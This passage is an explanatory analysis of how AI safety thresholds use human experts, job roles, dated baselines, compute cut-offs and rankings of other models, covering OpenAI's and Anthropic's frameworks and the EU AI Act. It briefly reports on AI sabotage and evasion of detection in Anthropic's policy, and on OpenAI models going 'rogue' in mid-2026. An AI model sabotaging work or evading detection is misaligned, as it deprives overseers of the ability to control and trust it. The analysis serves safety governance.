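Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted better than the best participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US job market on this kind of task, but had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, which concerns replacing scarce human experts. Its reasons included the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic treats the RNA test as an early warning,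 and describes a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known weapons. It wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes this threshold, but "conservatively" treated the model as if it did. The model therefore has safeguards such as real-time filters and limits on who can be exempted from them. Anthropic based this decision partly on the VCT score, along with other tests and experts' attempts to misuse the model. The score did not trigger the safeguards automatically.

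Reflection AI reached a different conclusion about Beam, which beat the expert reference score on all four of its biology knowledge tests. The company rated the model's effect on biological risk as "Limited" after also considering how well the model performed multi-step tasks and whether it refused harmful requests. A high rank among experts can therefore lead to extra safeguards at one company and not at another. The Center for AI Safety reports that xAI added safeguards as a result of the VCT paper, which compared models with virologists.

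### Precaution without an exact percentile

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to know exactly how many experts a model beats. If a model that gives better advice than most virologists needs safeguards, it needs them whether it beats 81% of virologists or 99%. Even a very small panel can be enough to show that a model beats most of them. If a model beats all six experts on a panel, the lower limit of the interval is 54%, just above the median.

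This is a good defence of acting on results like o3's, but it also means that a low score against a small panel should rarely reassure anyone. Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below the experts' can be a natural threshold for ruling out risk. But if a model beats only three experts out of ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the model could still be better than the median expert. A cautious developer would use the upper limit and keep the safeguards. If the model beat 30 experts out of 100, the upper limit would be 40%, and the developer could rule out that the model was better than the median expert. Large panels are therefore most useful for showing that a model is weaker than the experts.

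Safeguards can also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A poor human baseline can make unnecessary restrictions more likely. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if participants have too little time or motivation, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

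Reflection AI points out that the VCT doesn't measure how much a model's answers help someone in a laboratory, and a more precise percentile would not settle that. An uplift study addresses it more directly by comparing how well people do a task with the model to how well they do it with ordinary tools such as a web search.

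## Human yardsticks in AI companies' safety frameworks

Results like those from the virology test inform decisions about safeguards. Each company sets out the rules for those decisions in its safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous abilities and the company's planned response to them. The level of ability at which that response begins is called a capability threshold. These policies have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

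OpenAI and Anthropic define ten capability thresholds between them, none of which uses a percentile. Most refer to people in some other way, such as by job title, level of education or what researchers achieved by a certain year.

### Ten thresholds and no percentiles

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High without safeguards against severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

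This text, version 2, dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. It was still using the same categories and levels in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment of two new models against them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

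| Company | Threshold | How it refers to people | Baseline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Help for a "novice" with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help for an expert, or work with no human involved | None |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | No comparison with people | None |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | No comparison with people | None |
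| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | A mid-career research engineer as an assistant | 2024 |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | A "superhuman" research scientist, or a much faster pace of progress | 2024, for the pace |
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Help for people with, for example, a science degree | None |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | A substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists | AI models of 2023 |
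| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No comparison with people | None |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | The company's whole research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | Before AI contributed significantly |

"Superhuman" is the term closest to a percentile. Morris and colleagues define it on their scale as better than 100% of people, but OpenAI uses the word in its threshold without defining it there.

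Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a count of people instead of a percentile. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives "hundreds" as an example. If there are 300 such specialists, they are the top 1% of 30,000 scientists in related fields, or the top 0.01% of three million researchers of all kinds. With a count, Anthropic doesn't have to choose between those groups, just as Kaggle can give gold to the best ten teams without knowing how many entered. But someone still has to decide which specialists qualify as world-leading.

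### Which novice?

Both companies have a threshold for AI models that help non-experts make known types of weapon. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives undergraduate STEM degrees as an example. A physics graduate fits Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's, since physics may not count as relevant to biological weapons.

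The choice of group and measure can change the result of a test. Suppose 1% of physics graduates complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools and 4% with a model's help, while the figures for biology graduates are 10% and 20%. The physicists' success rate quadruples and the biologists' only doubles, yet the biologists gain more in percentage points (ten, against three for the physicists). A company looking for "meaningful" or "significant" help could reasonably use either group and either measure, so it should choose the group and the measure before it sees the results.

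### A mid-career engineer for every researcher

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with their 2024 baseline. GPT-5.4 Thinking did not reach the threshold in March 2026. In November, according to the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first publicly released model above it. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI announced alongside Astra, did not reach the threshold.

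The wording does not make clear which engineers count. "Mid-career" could mean five years of experience or fifteen, and "highly performant" could mean the best half of the group or the best tenth. The group could be OpenAI's own engineers, those at leading AI companies, or everyone with that job. If OpenAI's engineers are on average one standard deviation better than engineers in general, and both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an engineer who just makes the top quarter overall would be at the 37th percentile within OpenAI. The choice of group could therefore decide whether that person counts as highly performant. A standard based on OpenAI's own staff would also rise whenever the company hired better people.

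The date in the sentence applies to the researchers' output, not to the engineer, though OpenAI presumably means a 2024 engineer too. An engineer who manages a team of AI agents in 2026 can probably do much more than a 2024 engineer could, so using today's engineers as the standard would raise the threshold.

The value of an assistant also depends on the researcher's work. If engineering takes up a share *s* of the work on each project, and the assistant does all of it while the researcher does the rest, the number of projects they complete is multiplied by

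1/(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 20%, that is a gain of 25%. At 50%, output doubles. Above 50%, an assistant who works no faster than the researcher can't keep up, so the researcher has to help with the engineering and output stays at double. One engineer per researcher could therefore mean anything from a modest improvement to twice as much research.

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that, in mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort rather than results, so it doesn't show that each researcher had the equivalent of three assistants. If an agent-workday achieves a third as much as a good engineer does in a day, 3.1 of them achieve about as much as one engineer. They could achieve less if agents often repeat work or pursue ideas that fail. The figure is also an average, so a small group of researchers could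 be running most of the agents, whereas the threshold refers to *every* researcher.

OpenAI uses job titles for its research goals too. In September it said that it had, by its own metrics, built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". This definition describes tasks and supervision, so it depends less on how good actual interns are. It would be more exact if it specified how long or difficult the tasks are.

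### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's policies have used several human yardsticks for AI research and autonomy. Under the first version, from 2023, the company tested models on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split that threshold into two levels, one for the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work" and a higher one for the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems.

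Anthropic's condition of *full* automation is demanding, even though an entry-level researcher sounds like a lower standard than OpenAI's mid-career engineer. To replace a researcher, a model has to do the whole job, including awkward tasks that rarely come up, with no human colleague to take over the parts it can't do. A model that handled 90% of an entry-level researcher's work might be a very useful assistant and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

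On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose not to rely on its assessment alone and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

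Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the entry-level threshold. The July version recommends that developers make a case against sabotage once they rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act alone and evade detection. A company can check how much access it has given a model without deciding whether the model is as good as a junior employee, but the model's capacity to evade detection is harder to judge.

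### Replacing the whole staff, or doubling the pace

The July policy's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

This has an advantage over the entry-level wording because Anthropic knows exactly who is in the group. However, the group will change as the company hires, and replacing all of it includes replacing its best members. Whether a model meets the cost condition also depends on the price of computing as well as the model's ability. If running enough copies of a model to do the staff's work costs eight times as much as employing them, the model is below the threshold, but it would cross the threshold if the price of computing fell by half.

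The second way is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically. In the February rewrite, the standard was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic has changed this part twice since then. In April, it clarified that it meant overall progress.

AI can double the pace of efficiency gains without doubling the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined gain of 9×. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81×. If AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains, from 3× to 9× a year, but companies build data centres no faster, the combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27×, or a year and a half's normal progress. To reach 81× while computing power still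 only triples, efficiency would have to improve by 27× in a year, three times the normal pace.

In July Anthropic also addressed whether to count AI that merely makes up for a slowdown. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at least twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without them over three or more generations of models. The table applies both conditions, assuming that the fastest such progress was 9× a year.

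| Case | Expected without AI's help | Actual progress | Compared with expected pace | Compared with fastest past pace | Both conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 3× | 9× | Double | The same | No |
| AI speeds up efficiency gains only | 9× | 27× | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| AI speeds up everything | 9× | 81× | Double | Double | Yes |

In the first case AI produces half of the progress, yet Anthropic would not count it as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic explains that the trend may well stay constant if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The choice is consistent with that purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing the threshold for pace.

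The July wording also no longer includes specific years. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because nothing special happened in 2018, but Anthropic now has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If the fastest pace was 6× a year up to 2023 and 9× a year in the two years after that, the new standard is either 36× or 81×, depending on that decision. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

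### The case for a job role

Unlike a percentile, a job title gives some idea of what a model can do. A research engineer writes and debugs code, sets up experiments and works out why they failed. A model could score better than 75% of engineers on a coding test without being able to set up an experiment or work out why it failed. In Popham's terms, the role is partly a criterion, because it refers to a body of work as well as to the people who do it.

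Job roles are also practical yardsticks, because a company's managers already know roughly what an extra engineer would contribute and don't need to recruit a panel or worry about who volunteered. A rough standard can be good enough if the consequences of a mistake are limited. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires stronger security controls, and the company describes it as a milestone for preparing for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, judges that the High threshold is not too high, since models below it "aren't scary in this category".

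A job title doesn't specify which tasks a model must be able to do. Two assessors can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it matches a mid-career engineer, because one may be thinking of debugging and the other of designing new experiments. The company makes the final judgement, and it has extra work to do if a model is above the threshold. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High "rather than dodging", which suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the admission under the threshold's wording.

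Jobs also change. If AI agents write most of the code, engineers spend their time giving instructions and checking results, and a model that could do an engineer's whole 2024 job would match only part of the new one. Companies could keep the threshold fixed by publishing a list of tasks from the job as it was in a stated year, along with how well people in the role did them. The list would define the threshold, and the people's results, which could include a percentile, would show how hard it was.

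### What a dated baseline solves

If a threshold doesn't give a date for its human baseline, a company might compare each new model with the way people work now, which already includes help from the previous model. Suppose every year's models raise researchers' output by 20%. A comparison with the year before will always show a gain of 20%, so a threshold of double the output would never be reached. If the baseline is fixed at the first year, output more than doubles after four years and the threshold is reached.

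The same reasoning explains the footnote in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Once one model can stand in for a rare specialist, a second model with the same ability adds little for people who already have the first, but both count as dangerous when compared with what was available in 2023.

The years matter too. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry predates ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes the early chatbots. If 5% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with the models of 2023 and 20% with a new model, the new model has multiplied their success by four on the first baseline and by two on the second. (Anthropic uses its 2023 baseline for teams with specialist training, so the two companies' thresholds would not apply to the same people in any case.)

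A dated baseline works only if someone recorded what people could do at the time. For the growth charts in the obesity example, the US government had weighed and measured thousands of children. For OpenAI's 2024 baseline, the equivalent would be a record of which tasks its researchers did that year, how long the tasks took, how good the results were and which tools the researchers used. The tools matter because many programmers were already using AI by 2024, so the baseline is not one of unaided work.

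New employees are also a difficulty, because someone who was a student in 2024 has no baseline as an OpenAI researcher. The company could compare them with colleagues who had similar experience in 2024, but if the staff has doubled since then, it would have to estimate baselines for half of them.

### Measuring people without AI

If the record is missing, a company could try to recreate it by asking people to work without AI. This is harder than it used to be because AI is now part of ordinary research. At a company that uses three agent-workdays for each human workday, people rarely work without AI unless someone arranges it.

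People who agree to an experiment that requires working without AI may not be typical. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers work twice as fast with AI and the other 50 gain nothing from it. If only the second 50 are willing to give it up for a month, the experiment will show no effect, even though AI cuts the whole group's average working time by a quarter. Similar bias can arise if everyone takes part but each person leaves out the tasks for which they most want AI.

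Lack of practice has the opposite effect. A task that took a programmer ten hours in 2024 may take the same person twelve hours unaided today, and six with AI. The new experiment would show that AI halves the time, but compared with the 2024 record the saving would be 40%. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, since one depends on who takes part and the other on how much skill they have lost.

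The 2021 baseline for weapons is even harder to recreate. Researchers can take chatbots away from a control group, but they would also have to remove AI-written answers from the group's search results, and participants may have used AI throughout their degrees. Companies could reduce the problem by collecting human results now for tests they expect to need in a few years, but results from 2026 could not replace the missing ones from 2021 or 2024.

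### Can anyone measure OpenAI's Critical threshold?

OpenAI gives a leading and a lagging indicator that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model produces "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then stop further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

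The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold can't be measured. According to the post, OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to tell whether the progress between two releases is equivalent, and no number for "several months". The post adds that OpenAI certifies itself. In the company's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three categories without external evaluators.

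OpenAI's example supports the first objection. The framework refers to the step from the o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks". If that is a fifth of the original time, the step originally took about 20 weeks. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released o3 in April 2025. Counting from the preview, the step took 14 weeks to the announcement or 31 weeks to the release, so a fifth of the time could be about three weeks or about six.

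The post also calls the threshold too permissive, contrasting OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is 9× a year, so twice the pace gives 81× and five times the pace gives about 59,000×. The companies measure progress differently, so the gap may not be quite that large, and OpenAI's leading indicator could apply first. Still, a model could double the pace of AI research without triggering OpenAI's lagging indicator.

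The proposed replacement is to stop when an independent body judges that a model's "time horizon" has passed two months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. A number of months is much clearer than a generation of models, and outsiders could check it. It is still a human yardstick, however, and timing three people on each of 20 two-month tasks would take ten years of working time in total. The testers would also have to decide whether those people could use AI, which could make a two-month task much shorter.

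Removing the comparison with people does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model can find and exploit serious software flaws without human intervention. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models went "rogue", a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that if the episode did not count as Critical, the company needed to explain "how this threshold works". On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level. It had paused one type of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about its safeguards.

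## Thresholds set relative to other AI models

Some rules for AI compare a model with other models instead of with people, and this reference group changes much faster. Epoch AI, which maintains an index of language models' capabilities, found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The set of "most advanced models" can therefore change every few months, even if the older models stay the same.

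### Adding models to the group

Suppose a regulator ranks 40 models by ability and carries out extra checks on the top 10%, which is four models. Developers then release 60 weaker models. The top 10% of 100 is ten, so six more of the original models now need extra checks, although nobody has altered them.

Stronger new models have the opposite effect. If developers add ten of them to the original 40, the model that ranked fourth becomes fourteenth of 50. It falls outside the top 10%, which is now five models, and no longer gets the checks, even though it is as capable as before and as useful to anyone who wants to misuse it.

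| Group | Size of the top 10% | Rank of the original fourth model | In the top 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40 | 4 | 4th | Yes |
| With 60 weaker models | 10 | 4th | Yes |
| With 10 stronger models | 5 | 14th | No |
| With 10 stronger and 90 weaker models | 14 | 14th | Yes |

If a model ranks *r*th of *N*, and then *s* stronger and *w* weaker models arrive, it is in the top 10% when

*r* + *s* ≤ 0.1 × (*N* + *s* + *w*).

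A model in the last place within the top 10% therefore needs nine weaker newcomers to make up for each stronger one.

A threshold can also be relative without being a percentile. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of their country's median. That line moves with the median, but the share of people below it can rise or fall. A rule for AI could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run. Smaller new runs would not change the cut-off, but a single much larger one could remove several models. If the five largest runs used 100, 50, 20, 12 and 5 units, the rule would cover the first four. A new run of 300 units would raise the cut-off from 10 to 30 and remove the models at 20 and 12.

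### The "most advanced" models in EU law

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk. One way for a model to enter this class is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives the same definition, on the grounds that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

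This definition includes no fraction or date. On a strict reading, only models level with the very best would qualify, perhaps one or two at a time. On a looser reading, the most advanced models could include the best one from each of a dozen companies. If models are always compared with today's best, one could qualify in the spring but not in the autumn. If they are compared with the best models at some earlier date, the number that qualify can only grow.

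The law also has a simpler test. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still contained that number, six days before the rules on AI models became enforceable, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can also put a model trained with less computing power in the systemic-risk class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

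In practice, this test covers many models that are far from the most advanced. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, the latest from mid-2025, that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It estimated the totals for 25 of them, and the highest was 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, or 46 times the EU threshold. By these estimates, only five of the other 24 used at least a tenth as many operations as Grok-3, and Mistral Large used about a fortieth as many.

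Outsiders can't always tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Epoch AI inferred some of its figures from benchmark scores, and when it checked this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the true figure could easily be below the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it. Inflection-2 may be exactly at the threshold, since its developer reported 10²⁵ operations. That is enough for Epoch AI's list, but the law requires more than 10²⁵.

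*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring capabilities more directly by combining the results of many benchmarks. The Commission's research centre published the study without necessarily endorsing it. The study uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. This is closer to the legal definition than counting operations, but the weights depend on which models and benchmarks the analysts include, and someone still has to decide how close to the best score a model must be.

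### Raising or lowering the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. It doesn't specify whether the thresholds should go up or down.

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of the same ability, so a threshold meant to catch models of that ability would have to fall. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise.

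The table assumes that each year the efficiency of training methods triples, as in Anthropic's example, and the largest training run grows 4.6-fold, the trend Epoch AI reports.

| Years from now | Threshold that tracks the same ability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |

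After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,600. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ would achieve neither aim, because it would miss efficient models with the original level of ability and include many models well behind the leaders.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds of this kind as one tool among many, but calls for more research on the trends relevant to updating them. It describes "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better methods, as a highly promising alternative. A fixed threshold in effective compute would stay closer to the same level of ability over time, but regulators would still have to choose between keeping that level fixed and moving it with the leading models.

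### A frozen frontier for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. These developers can rely mainly on low-cost tests as long as their models stay behind the frontier as it stood at a stated date, for which METR suggests early 2024. The developer chooses several benchmarks and sets a threshold on each, somewhat below the best scores at that date. A model that reaches any one of these thresholds needs more thorough testing.

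METR leaves the scores blank but lists results for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o got 85.7% and o1 got 91.8%. OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024, so a developer that based its threshold on o1's score would be using a later frontier than the one METR names.

This reference group is fixed, like the children on the growth charts, so the share of new models that surpass it will keep growing. A fixed group is an advantage for safety, because people have had more than two years to find out what the models of early 2024 can do. A developer therefore has some evidence about the risks of a model that is weaker than all of them, but no such evidence about one that is only weaker than this year's best.

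A moving frontier could also postpone thorough testing forever, much as an undated human baseline can. If a developer's models always scored 15 points below the current best model, they would never reach the moving frontier, though they would eventually reach a fixed one if their scores kept rising.

The template tests for dangerous knowledge separately from general ability, with human experts among the comparisons. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. A model with special training on chemical or biological data needs the thorough tests whatever its scores. Once a model is past the pre-frontier stage, its safeguards depend on what it can do, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, rather than on how it compares with other models.

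### What counts as one model

A regulator has to decide what counts as a model before it can calculate the top 10%. Developers often release several versions of a model. If they publish its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can train it further and release their own versions.

Suppose the best of 40 models has published weights, and users release ten fine-tuned copies, each slightly weaker than the original but stronger than the second-best model. There are now 50 models, and the best model and four of its copies fill all five places in the top 10%. The models previously ranked second, third and fourth drop out of the top 10%, although they may be the only serious alternatives to the best model.

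Counting each training run once avoids this. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI acknowledges that some such variants could be significant in their own right. The extra training made R1, for example, much better at difficult mathematics. A regulator could count the two as one model when calculating a percentile, but test both for dangerous abilities.

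Which models a top 10% threshold covers also depends on the choice of database, as it does for papers in citation analysis. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ operations, but only 156 met its criteria for a "notable" model, such as being highly cited or widely used. A top 10% rule would cover 32 models from the full list and about 16 from the shorter one.

A regulator can apply a fixed threshold without knowing how many models exist. Ten new copies of one model would not affect any other model's status. The regulator would still have to decide whether each copy of a covered model needs its own checks.

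### Win rates on leaderboards

Public rankings of models have run into the same problem. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the original aim was to test every language model CRFM had access to on a representative set of tasks. HELM ranked the models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests.

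Adding new models to a comparison can change the existing models' win rates and their order. Suppose models A and B each win one of two tests, so both have a mean win rate of 50%. If models C and D are then added, A and B may no longer be tied.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean score | Mean win rate among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 83% |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 50% |
| C | 75 | 50 | 62.5 | 50% |
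| D | 72 | 40 | 56 | 17% |

A is far ahead of B because C and D both scored between A and B on the first test and below both on the second. If C and D had instead scored between A and B on the second test and below both on the first, B would have had 83% and A 50%. The developer of A could therefore improve A's position by entering weaker versions of A that do well on the first test.

Mean scores don't have this problem, since B's mean is 72.5 whichever other models are included. Stanford CRFM uses them on its later leaderboard for Arabic. But with mean scores, a test with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one on which all the models do about equally well. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

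### How many models a regulator would have to check

The main practical argument for a relative threshold is that fixed ones cover more and more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU threshold) by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. It also projected how many models a year would use more than a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run.

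| Scenario | Total above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | Near the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 528 | 56 |

The first column of figures is a running total and the second is for a single year, so they are not directly comparable. But the number of models near the largest training run grows by only about 11% a year in the median scenario, while the total above the fixed threshold grows almost eightfold in three years.

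In another forecast from 2025, the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also grows, reaching 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. But the median number within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16. Going from the 33 models on Epoch AI's list to 165 would take about 38 new models a year, compared with about 15 a year between the release of GPT-4 and mid-2025.

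*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the EU's evaluation unit, which would have more than two people per model if it had 15 models to check, and about one per model if it had 33. With 165 models, each person would have between four and five. The real difference in workload would be smaller, because many old models will be out of use by 2028 and a company can often reuse its safety work for similar models. Enforcement has only just begun, as the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

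American rules have also used fixed numbers. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses the EU law alongside Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a main threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather than by comparing it with other models.

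### A percentile instead of a fixed number

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, proposes "dynamic" thresholds. It draws on the work of Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab. One option it describes is to choose several benchmarks for ability, safety or risk, update them regularly, and give extra scrutiny to models that score in the "upper percentiles".

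Cohere's main argument is that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Fixed thresholds work well for low birth weight, where the link between the measurement and the harm is well established, but in AI a small model can outperform a much larger one. One of Cohere's examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A developer could also keep training compute just below the threshold and improve the model in other ways.

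These are good reasons to measure something other than training compute, but not necessarily to use a percentile. A regulator could address both problems by replacing 10²⁵ operations with a fixed score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Cohere's separate justification for the percentile is that the threshold would keep up with the state of the art without policymakers having to keep revising it. It would also guarantee that inspectors always have some current models to examine, which would help a new agency build expertise.

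A percentile threshold creates more work as the number of models grows. On Epoch AI's trend, the number of notable models released with known training compute would rise from 61 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, so the top 10% would grow from six models a year to 14. A rule that covered the ten best new models each year would keep this number steady.

Cohere also suggests separate thresholds for different kinds of model, so that a biological model would not be compared with chatbots. This makes the comparison fairer but the groups smaller. The top 10% of 12 biological models is 1.2 models, and one new release could change whether a particular model is covered.

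### Steady work and steady protection

A relative threshold suits a regulator looking for new dangers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators should concentrate on the world's most advanced models, because dangerous abilities will probably appear there first. It would use compute thresholds to identify those models. Since a compute threshold is a fixed number, it would have to be raised as the leading models grow to keep serving this relative aim.

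Relative thresholds work poorly for known dangers. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when 20 better models come out. In a group of 40 models, a top-10% rule imposes extra checks on four, whether all 40 have this ability or none do. A threshold based on the ability itself would impose checks on all 40 in the first case and on none in the second.

A fixed number of training operations is not tied to an ability in this way. Developers can make a model more capable without more training operations by using better training methods or by giving the finished model more computing power while it works on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computing power could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. However, a model as good as GPT-4 may not be able to use 100,000 times its usual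 computing power without much more research. Including the extra power in the threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer trained it.

A regulator could use both kinds of threshold. It might thoroughly test the ten most capable new models each year, and require safeguards for any model, new or old, that reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability. If ten stronger models arrived, the fourth-ranked of the original 40 would lose its priority for testing but keep any safeguards it already had.
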